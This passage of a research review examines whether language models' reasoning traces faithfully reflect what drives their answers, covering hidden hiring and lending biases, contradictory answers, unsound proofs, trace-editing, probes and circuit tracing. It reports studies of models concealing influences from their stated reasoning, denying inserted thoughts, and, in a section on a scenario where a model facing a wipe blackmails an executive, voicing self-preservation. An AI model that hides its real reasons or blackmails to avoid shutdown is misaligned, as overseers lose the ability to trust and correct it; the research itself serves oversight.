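Training a model to reason did not reduce the number of unverbalised biases either. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, but only QwQ-32B had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Each had three unverbalised biases in lending. Chua and Evans had found that reasoning models cite planted cues far more often than ordinary models do, 59% of the time against 7%. One pair of models on one task is thin evidence, but it suggests that this advantage may not extend to biases the model already had, which are harder for it to spot than a planted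 sentence about a Stanford professor.

### Edits that change more than they should

All of these results depend on the two versions differing only in the factor under test, which is difficult to arrange. To test whether models prefer long résumés, GPT-4.1-mini shortened some of them but also deleted accomplishments, so a preference for the longer versions could have been sensible. GPT-5.2 checked the candidate factors and rejected 42% of them, including résumé length.

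Some edits that changed more than the intended trait were not screened out. Gemma 3 27B rejected a man's request for a vacation loan when he wrote casually and approved it when he wrote formally. But in the casual version he says he wants to relax and have a great time, while in the formal one he describes a "much-needed" break for himself and his family, so the model may have responded to the mention of his family. The edits meant to add knowledge of Spanish also added experience translating documents, a separate skill.

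The loan and university applications are synthetic, and some are implausible. One janitor earns $156,564, and one version of Garcia's application describes him as Hindu, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge is an unlikely combination. A model might treat such applicants differently from real ones.

The program can also find only factors that o3 suggests, and its strict thresholds miss small effects. In five runs on the same model and task, it found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. No two runs found opposite effects. The program's list is therefore much stronger evidence that the factors on it affect decisions than that other factors do not.

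### Hiring prompts that resemble real ones

The résumés in that audit came from Karvonen and Marks (2025). *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* tested whether instructions against discrimination still work when a hiring prompt looks like a real one. The instructions worked with a bare prompt, where race changed the interview rate by at most about 2 percentage points in four open models.

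Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, taken from Meta's careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. Removing the description's language about welcoming people from all backgrounds made little difference.

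The measurable gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. An employer who had tested the model without that instruction would have concluded that reasoning had solved the problem.

A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the biased models' reasoning traces. Karvonen and Marks also examined Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning mode, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. The decision flipped on 63 résumés, and none of the traces acknowledged a demographic factor.

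The traces may have left out race partly because the prompts all warned against discrimination. Citing race would have revealed that the model had broken this instruction, much as citing the book would have in the algebra experiment, where the model was not supposed to use it. But the university admissions prompt in the audit by Arcuschin and colleagues contains no such warning, and most models' traces left out race and gender there too.

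Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' activations. At each layer, they compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people and used the difference to define a direction $\mathbf{u}$, scaled to length 1. They did the same for gender. While the model read a résumé, they changed each activation $\mathbf{v}$ to

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle - b)\,\mathbf{u}$$

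where $\langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u} \rangle$ is how far $\mathbf{v}$ extends along the direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 3 along $\mathbf{u}$ and the other averages 1, then $b$ is 2, and every activation ends up at 2 whoever the candidate is.

Karvonen and Marks's edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni network. Before the edit, models had favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Its success here is good evidence that the models were responding to race, and not only to the prestige or location that a college name also conveys, because Karvonen and Marks had derived their directions from other texts that did not involve these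 colleges.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad academic test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It also requires access to the model's activations, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

### Résumés without names

Many employers remove names from résumés to prevent discrimination. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could still infer ethnicity and gender from other details. They wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore and made 40 variants of each, adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The 18 models they studied could identify ethnicity and gender from these details almost perfectly. Languages alone were enough to identify ethnicity, while identifying gender required a combination of activities and hobbies.

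In one test, a model chose between each variant and the same résumé without the extra details. The win rates of the best and worst groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually ranked first and Indian candidates last. When the models scored résumés one at a time, Malay women ranked last. So the preference for women and minorities in the other two audits does not hold for language models in general.

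Asking models for a two- or three-sentence rationale before the decision did not make their decisions fairer. The average gap went from 6.5 to 7.2 points. It shrank for some models and grew for others, and none of the tests for a consistent effect was significant.

Some of the added details could matter to an employer. Being in a robotics club suggests technical interest, and Mandarin is useful in a country where three quarters of residents are Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't ask for it. Tan and colleagues found a similar ranking of groups across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, so job relevance is less likely to explain the whole gap. They present their figures as a measure of how sensitive models are to such details, not as an estimate of discrimination in real hiring.

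### Reversed questions that get the same answer

Factual comparisons avoid much of the trouble with edits because swapping two names reverses the correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is book A longer than book B?" and "Is book B longer than book A?" The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair.

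Gemini 1.5 Pro gave opposite answers to two questions comparing the lengths of Robert Jordan's *The Great Hunt* and Mark Danielewski's *House of Leaves*. Its answer to the first was that *The Great Hunt* is longer, and its answer to the second was that *House of Leaves* is longer. The reasoning traces for both questions gave *House of Leaves* about 700 pages. *The Great Hunt* had over 800 pages in seven of the ten traces for the first question, but about 600 in all ten for the second. Each comparison follows correctly from the page counts in its trace.

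Other models changed the argument instead. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared their latitudes and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

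Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues ran each question ten times and counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no on that whole type of question, and it had to be less accurate on the question where that answer was wrong. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1.84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.37% for DeepSeek R1. With a short reasoning budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had two such pairs, or 0.04%.

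That last figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because the model declined to answer at least once on 27% of the questions. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it declined far less often, and its rate rose to 0.25%. It sometimes used the extra tokens to invent reasons for an answer.

Ambiguous questions also make the lowest rates hard to interpret. One pair of questions was about the area of Mérida, which is 27 square kilometres according to one source and 59 according to another. Earlier versions of the work reported rates between 3.2% and 19.6%, which stricter filtering then lowered. In a check of 300 pairs that passed the final filter, about 2% were still ambiguous. That could explain much of a rate below 1%, though not a rate of 13%.

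The contradictions may also arise because the order of the names affects which facts the model recalls. If it recalls 800 pages under one wording and 600 under the other, each trace could accurately describe reasoning from faulty recall. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled this out in general. But in the median model, 18% of the unfaithful pairs involved a change of argument with no change in the facts, which faulty recall cannot explain. The consistent tendency toward one answer within a type of question also fits better with an answer chosen before the reasoning.

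### Correct answers with missing proofs

The same paper covers 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked only at correct answers and searched the traces for plainly illogical steps that helped the model reach its answer and that it never acknowledged as faulty. A model flagged candidates and people reviewed them.

One problem asks which positive whole numbers $n$ give the equation $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$ a solution in positive whole numbers. The answer is $n = 1$, where $a = 3$, $b = 2$, $c = 3$ works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for $n = 2$, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any $n$ from 2 upwards, but the trace contains no such examination. A grader who checked only the answer would have given full marks, and a hurried reader might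 have thought the sentence summarized a proof.

Steps like this appeared in 13 of 69 correct answers (18.84%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode and in 5 of 114 (4.39%) with it. For DeepSeek, they appeared in 3 of 81 correct answers (3.70%) from V3, an ordinary model, and in 2 of 172 (1.16%) from R1. These percentages are based on small counts.

Filling in the working for answers memorised in training is not the whole explanation. The equation comes from the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended, and reviewers confirmed 14 of the 17 cases that the search flagged in that year's problems. The stronger models also identified the steps as invalid when asked about them in a new conversation. This shows that they could detect the error, but not that they detected it while writing.

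In Barez and colleagues' terms, these traces are unsound, but it is less clear how unfaithful they are. If Claude guessed the answer after one failed attempt at $n = 2$, its trace records most of what happened, and only the claim to have examined the other cases is false.

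## Experiments that edit or regenerate the trace

Claude Sonnet 4 gave suspected fraud as its reason for rejecting Andre Thompson's loan application. To test whether that remark affected the decision, a researcher could delete it, let the model continue from that point, and see whether the model still rejects the application.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran tests of this kind on a model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 traces per question for eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered the traces in four ways:

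- Truncation: they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the answer is already the same after one sentence of six, the other five did not change it.
- Inserted mistake: they put an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrase: they had a model reword the beginning of the trace, to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information.
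- Filler: they replaced the whole trace with rows of dots, to see whether the model only needed more rounds of computation.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. Lanham and colleagues changed the 24 in the trace to 20. The written step clearly mattered in this case, because the model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

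Writing a trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model got 82% to 96% of those science questions right without a trace, which left little room for a trace to improve its score. On seven of the eight sets tested, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than the larger model did.

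Lanham and colleagues test whether the trace affects the answer, which is only part of faithfulness. They point out that a trace may affect the answer yet misreport the reasoning, and that one written after the answer is settled may still be accurate.

### Putting a number on one step

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. A step might move the probability of an answer from 60% to 99% without changing which answer is most likely. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, measure the influence of step $i$ as the drop in the log-probability of the original answer when they replace that step:

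$$s_i = \ln \frac{\Pr(A \mid P, C)}{\Pr(A \mid P, C_i)}$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $C$ is the original trace, $A$ is the answer it led to and $C_i$ is the altered trace, made by replacing step $i$ with an irrelevant fact from the same subject area and having the model rewrite the rest. The logarithm of the ratio equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. A score of $s$ means that the original answer has become $e^s$ times less likely, so if its probability falls from 90% to 30%, the score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1.

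For Mistral 7B, a small open model, the average score was 1.16 on school mathematics, so replacing a typical step made the answer about three times less likely. On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, the score was 0.07, a factor of only 1.07. The result also depends on what happens to the later steps. The mathematics score was 1.10 when Swaroop and colleagues left them unchanged, and 3.95, a factor of about 50, when they deleted the step and everything after it.

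Swaroop and colleagues call this score faithfulness and train models to raise it. But a model scores higher when an irrelevant fact misleads it than when it recognises the fact as irrelevant and recovers, so a model that reasons more carefully could score lower.

### Filler and paraphrase in newer models

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues found that filler text did not improve accuracy, which they took as evidence against hidden computation. They also found that paraphrasing the reasoning did little harm, which they took as evidence against information hidden in the wording. Newer models give different results on both tests.

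Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition problems without any working. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt also included a count from 1 to 300 before the answer. Rows of dots or meaningless Latin helped about as much. A real trace helped much more, raising accuracy to 90.6%. Filler can also reduce accuracy, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro, which fell from 53% to 32% on generated arithmetic.

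*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives more direct evidence from DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. When the numbers a model had stored at the filler positions for one question were transplanted into another, the answers swapped too. So if an answer stays the same when a researcher replaces the trace with dots, the model may have needed no working, or it may have done some while it read the dots.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the paraphrase test among seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine open reasoning models. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the insertion of false statements. The rewording had removed phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". Normally about 15% of the sentences in these traces expressed doubt, but after a paraphrase only about 8% did, because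 the models carried on in the more confident style. Seven of the nine also wrote shorter traces.

The drop in accuracy after paraphrasing more likely came from the loss of a habit of checking than from the loss of information hidden in the wording, which the test was meant to detect. Adding the word "Wait" after an early paraphrase recovered 3 percentage points of accuracy on logic problems, which fits this explanation but does not rule out others.

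### Models repair the damage

When a model's answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted into its reasoning, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have read the mistake and corrected it. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed single numbers in correct solutions to school mathematics problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. Sometimes the model pointed out the error and fixed it, and sometimes the right number reappeared without comment. Only the corrections made without comment suggest that the model got its answer from something other than the written steps.

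All three models recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. In GPT-4, the larger error made open corrections more common and silent ones rarer, while in the other two models it mainly increased silent corrections. Counting only final answers would not reveal this difference.

Reasoning models are very good at recovering from disruptions to their traces. Von Recum and colleagues inserted false facts, random characters, Wikipedia paragraphs and the openings of unrelated traces. In most cases the model still reached the right answer in at least five of eight continuations. When a paragraph about slavery was inserted into a problem about two-digit numbers, one model wrote that it was off topic and returned to the problem. Recovering took more text, and a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the average trace by more than 50% in every model. But the study used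 only problems that all nine models had already solved, and recovery is probably harder on problems that a model can barely solve.

A model can react to text that doesn't fit without recognising that somebody has edited its trace. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, edited half of the traces they gave to four large open models and warned the models that some might have been edited. The models were usually only slightly better than chance at telling which traces had been edited, even when the second half of a trace was missing. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

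In another test, Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had been changed and asked them to identify it. The models identified an inserted irrelevant sentence 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but almost never identified a deleted or reworded step. This makes it less likely that models behave differently in these experiments because they detect that they are being tested. The researchers could not check the leading commercial models, whose developers do not let outsiders write into the trace.

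### Errors spread further on hard problems

A model is much more likely to follow an error in its reasoning, instead of repairing it, when the problem is hard for that model. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, then gave a wrong final answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

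Those three figures are not quite comparable, because the errors in the school mathematics were wrong numbers or operations and the others were misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of error on an easy and a hard arithmetic task:

| Error inserted | Wrong answers, school mathematics | Wrong answers, hard multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
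| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error led to wrong answers more often on the harder task. The same was true within MMLU, where all the questions have the same format. Errors led to wrong answers 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in the global facts category. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. A small model distilled from DeepSeek R1 rarely followed errors on any of the three sets, and its results didn't vary consistently with difficulty.

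The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Two people who checked a random sample judged that the error had spread in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. Their figures for MMLU and school mathematics were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three benchmarks stayed the same. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and under 1% to the kind of error. That understates the effect of the kind of error, since a wrong number did more than three times as much damage as a misleading statement on the hard arithmetic.

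Jia and Mu conclude that a model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks. But recovery from one bad step shows only that the model didn't need that step, since it still had the correct steps before it and wrote new ones afterwards. Like Kimi K2.5, it may need the trace as a whole but hardly any single step.

Still, these results fit well with the 2023 finding about model size. More problems are easy for a stronger model, so it will rely on its written steps for fewer of them.

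### Letting the model write the replacement

Handwritten edits have another problem. The model would probably not have written the inserted sentence at that point, so its reaction may be weak evidence about the effect of the sentences it does write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by resampling. They cut the trace at a chosen point and let the model write the rest many times.

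Their main test case is a blackmail scenario. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. The firm plans to wipe Alex at 5 pm, and the emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair.

Macar and colleagues tried to discourage a model from blackmail by adding sentences to its reasoning trace that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested a pause. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models or taken from the same model in a different context had little effect on how often it blackmailed. When the researchers instead let the model continue from the point where the sentence would go and picked out sentences with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped altogether.

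The difference was smaller in the text right after the insertion, where the model changed its plan after 67.4% of the resampled sentences and 64.7% of the handwritten ones, so most of the difference must have developed later in the trace. A better fit with the preceding text may not be the only reason a resampled sentence works, since it may also be more specific to the situation than a stock phrase such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this".

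### A stated motive that made almost no difference

To measure the effect of sentences that the model had written itself, Macar and colleagues took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek R1. They cut each trace before every sentence in turn and generated 100 continuations. They then selected the continuations that began with a sentence of a different meaning and compared the outcomes:

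$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\big(p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\|\,p(A)\big)$$

$S_i$ is the original sentence and $T_i$ is its replacement. $A$ is the outcome with the original sentence, and $A'$ is the outcome after resampling. The outcomes fall into six categories, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

By this measure, every type of sentence looked about equally important. But a model often returns to a missing idea a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues checked each continuation for the idea. If it came back, they cut the trace there and resampled again. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

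Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed what the model did, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For comparison, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 53% gives a divergence of about 0.002. Adding new ones made almost no difference either. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

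The experiment is good evidence that the model's statements about wanting to survive had very little effect on its decision to blackmail Kyle, even though a reader would naturally take them as the explanation. It is much weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part, and Macar and colleagues do not claim to have settled that. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, and this instruction remains when the sentence about survival is removed. The aim can also remain in a planning sentence, such as their example of a threat to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe.

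Resampling also takes a lot of compute. With 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 200 sentences requires 20,000 continuations, not counting any repeated rounds. Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model while it works.

### Inserted thoughts that the model does not admit to

Handwritten text can have a large effect if it tells the model exactly what to do. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open reasoning models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Albert Einstein. They then inserted a thought into the trace telling the model to leave that item out. The stated reason was either absurd (Einstein was a human, and the model hated humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific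 groups had misused his name).

Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. They counted a reply as an admission only if the model gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Item still listed, absurd reason | Item still listed, plausible reason | Admitted, absurd reason | Admitted, plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
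| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted thought, the item appeared in more than 99% of the lists. The models usually followed the thought but gave other explanations when asked, such as wanting to represent a variety of fields.

Some of the admission rates are probably too low. Judging by the number of replies, Hao and colleagues asked the question after every run with an inserted thought, including runs where the item stayed on the list and there was no omission to explain. DeepSeek R1 kept the item in 43.6% of its runs with a plausible reason. If none of those runs produced an admission, the rate among the others was about 63%, not 35.3%. The same correction raises its rate for absurd reasons only from 5.1% to about 7%, so R1 rarely admitted to those even when it left the item out.

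The inserted thoughts were direct instructions, so their effect doesn't show that ordinary sentences in a trace have nearly as much influence. The inserted reason was also visible to anyone who could read the trace, but it was missing from the later explanation. Many users of commercial models see only the answer and any explanation that comes with it.

### Reasoning written under the influence of a hint

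A trace can also carry an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues showed this by moving text between prompts. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 MMLU questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They ran each question 100 times in each version and found 40 questions for which the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these, they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

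They then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the first sentence of the trace and let the model finish it 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

The pasted text would not have had this effect if the model had taken its answer directly from the hint and the trace had played no part. The model also didn't treat the text as obviously flawed and start again. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint slightly affects which fact the model recalls or whether it goes back to check, and these small effects add up. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint than in those written without it.

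The comparison between runs with and without the hint is stronger evidence that the hint shaped the reasoning than the rising curve is. All 40 traces ended at the hinted answer, and a trace that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also make the model more likely to give that answer. The curve alone therefore does not measure the hint's influence.

This helps explain why tests of whether a trace mentions a hint often disagree with tests of whether the trace affects the answer. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that did not mention a hint and replaced each trace with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings, and 60% in one. In those cases, the model had been using the trace even though it left out the hint.

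Macar and colleagues looked for the same process in hiring, using résumés and prompts from Karvonen and Marks. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The versions of each résumé differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. They generated 500 traces for each version of eight résumés, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. A group's effect is the average change in the chance of an interview after the model writes a sentence from that group.

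Editing or regenerating the trace separates sentences that cause a decision from sentences that only signal it. The model almost always rejected the job candidate after writing "Therefore, the answer is no", but that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. Remarks that the candidate had held more senior jobs did make rejection more likely.

The sentences that helped or hurt candidates also appeared at different rates for Black women and White men, in the same direction as the model's overall bias, but the correlation was weak (0.25). A separate regression, which did not use resampling, attributed an average of 77.5% of the effect of race and gender to which groups of sentences appeared in the trace. This result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

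If that estimate is roughly right, most of the bias passed through the written reasoning. So a remark that a candidate is overqualified can cause the rejection, even though the trace doesn't mention that the candidate's name made the model more likely to write that remark.

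## Measurements inside the model

Rewriting a trace shows how its words affect the answer, but not what the model had already worked out when it wrote them, because that information is in the activations, the numbers the model computes internally. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers and change them while it runs.

### Reading and editing activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose the bank records a model's activations on its old loan files and trains a probe to tell East from West. If the probe also works on new files, the activations contain the postcode. But that would probably be true of both model A, which decides by the debt ratio, and model B, which decides by the postcode, because both read the whole file. A probe shows that the activations contain the information, but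 the model may not use it.

To test for use, the researcher edits the activations and checks whether the answer changes. One common edit resembles the one that Karvonen and Marks used against hiring bias. It subtracts some multiple of the activation's extent along a direction $\mathbf{d}$, of length 1, that represents the information:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

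With $\alpha = 1$, nothing is left along that direction. Larger values overshoot: an extent of 3 becomes −27 when $\alpha$ is 10.

If only the activation has changed, a different answer is evidence that the edit as a whole affected the output. The edit may change more than the intended concept, because directions for different concepts can overlap. For example, an edit aimed at religion might also remove information about income. A large $\alpha$ can also produce activations that never occur in normal use.

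### Answers that a probe can read before the text gives them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to look for early commitment, in which a model's answer is already fixed while its trace still reads as undecided. They collected traces from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of four-option questions: MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and the harder science questions of GPQA. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

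- Probe: a classifier read the activations for the text so far. Ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance, so the researchers used a type that learns which tokens to give more weight.
- Forced answer: they cut the trace off and made the model answer at once.
- Text reader: Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace so far and named the answer the model had settled on, or replied that the text did not yet show one.

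On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues summarise this by comparing how fast the methods improve. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over a trace while the text reader's rises from 30% to 95%, the gains are 0.15 and 0.65, and the gap is 0.50. (Their actual calculation fits a curve and averages the gap over short stretches of the trace.)

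| | Gap between probe and text reader | Gap between forced answer and text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is very clear for R1, but for GPT-OSS the gap shrinks by only about half on the harder questions, so its traces there still lagged behind its activations. The measure also misses a constant lead. If a probe stayed 20 points ahead of the text reader throughout, the measured gap would be zero.

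On an MMLU question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading did not change.

Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, which is a reasonable description of this trace, but an early reading is not always a final decision. In another of their examples, about the output of a line of Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in the answer that would be right for Python 2, a level at which a person may also have good reason to check. At step 38 the trace turned to Python 3, and both the trace and the probe's reading switched to a different answer.

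Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and using the probe's answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy. The rest of the trace therefore added little to the accuracy.

R1's visible changes of mind tend to accompany internal uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of its 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence started above 90% and never fell below it. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others. If the deliberation were all for show, the two rates would be the same. The paper's abstract overstates the result by saying that these steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, since they were nearly half as frequent in the confident traces as in the others.

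The timing is also unclear. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were twice as common just after a jump in the probe's reading, but on GPQA they were not. In GPT-OSS, the written change of mind tended to come first, which would fit the model changing its answer because of what it had written. These results changed substantially when the researchers used a different window size or jump size.

In the R1 family, the probe could decode the answer earlier in the trace for larger models. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that a larger model relied less on its trace than a smaller one did for the same questions.

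### A step-by-step count in nine models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the same thing in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using seven sets of reasoning problems. Their main tool was the logit lens. A model's last operation turns activations into probabilities for the next token, and the logit lens applies that operation to the activations of earlier layers. They counted a model as committed to the correct answer at a given step if the lens gave that answer a probability above 30%, and the trace as having reached it once the answer had appeared in the text.

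On average, the two labels matched on 61.9% of steps, which is low because two unrelated labels that were each positive half the time would match on 50%. But some mismatches are the reverse case, in which the answer is already in the text and the lens does not detect it.

Some of the individual results behind the average are also erratic. On MMLU-Pro, the labels matched on 89.5% of steps for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19.3% for the 14-billion version and 89.7% for the 32-billion version. The middle model seems unlikely to reason so differently from the other two, so the measure may be picking up something else, such as how each model words its answers.

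Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatch events into overlapping types. In 58.0% of them, the lens reading barely changed from one step to the next, which they interpret as text written after the model had settled on its answer. A flat reading might also mean that the lens never detected the answer. They separately labeled answers that were fixed at least two steps before the text stated them, and 85% of the flat-reading events did not have this label.

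The behavioural checks are more convincing. Replacing the text of steps with flat readings changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, and cutting the trace at one of these steps did less harm than cutting it at a random point. Much of this text therefore contributed little to the answer, regardless of what was happening in the activations.

They also edited the activations by subtracting the direction that corresponds to the answer's token. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this turned right answers into wrong ones or the reverse on 11 of 20 ProsQA planning problems, at whichever of four values of $\alpha$, from 1 to 10, had the largest effect. The edit worked best in the late layers, where subtracting a token's direction lowers that token's probability almost by construction. This result confirms that the lens reads something that affects the output, but it does not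 show that the answer was fixed early in the trace.

The two studies differ on when a trace is most informative. In R1, Boppana and colleagues found that text and activations changed together on hard questions, where the model needed its trace. Li and colleagues found less agreement where writing a trace improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. That correlation depends heavily on ProsQA, and the rank correlation was not statistically significant. The R1 result has better support because two separate methods, the probe and the forced answer, gave almost the same gap.

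### Two calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers use a probe to look for one piece of information at a time, and an attribution graph to try to map the steps that led to a particular word. To build the graph, they first train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing*. The replacement is built from features, units that often respond to a single recognisable concept. The graph shows which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output.

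The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The causal evidence comes from suppressing or boosting the same features in the original and checking how the output changes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, it answered Sacramento. The Texas step therefore helped determine the model's answer, even though the model had written nothing about Texas.

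They then asked it to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the sum, adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

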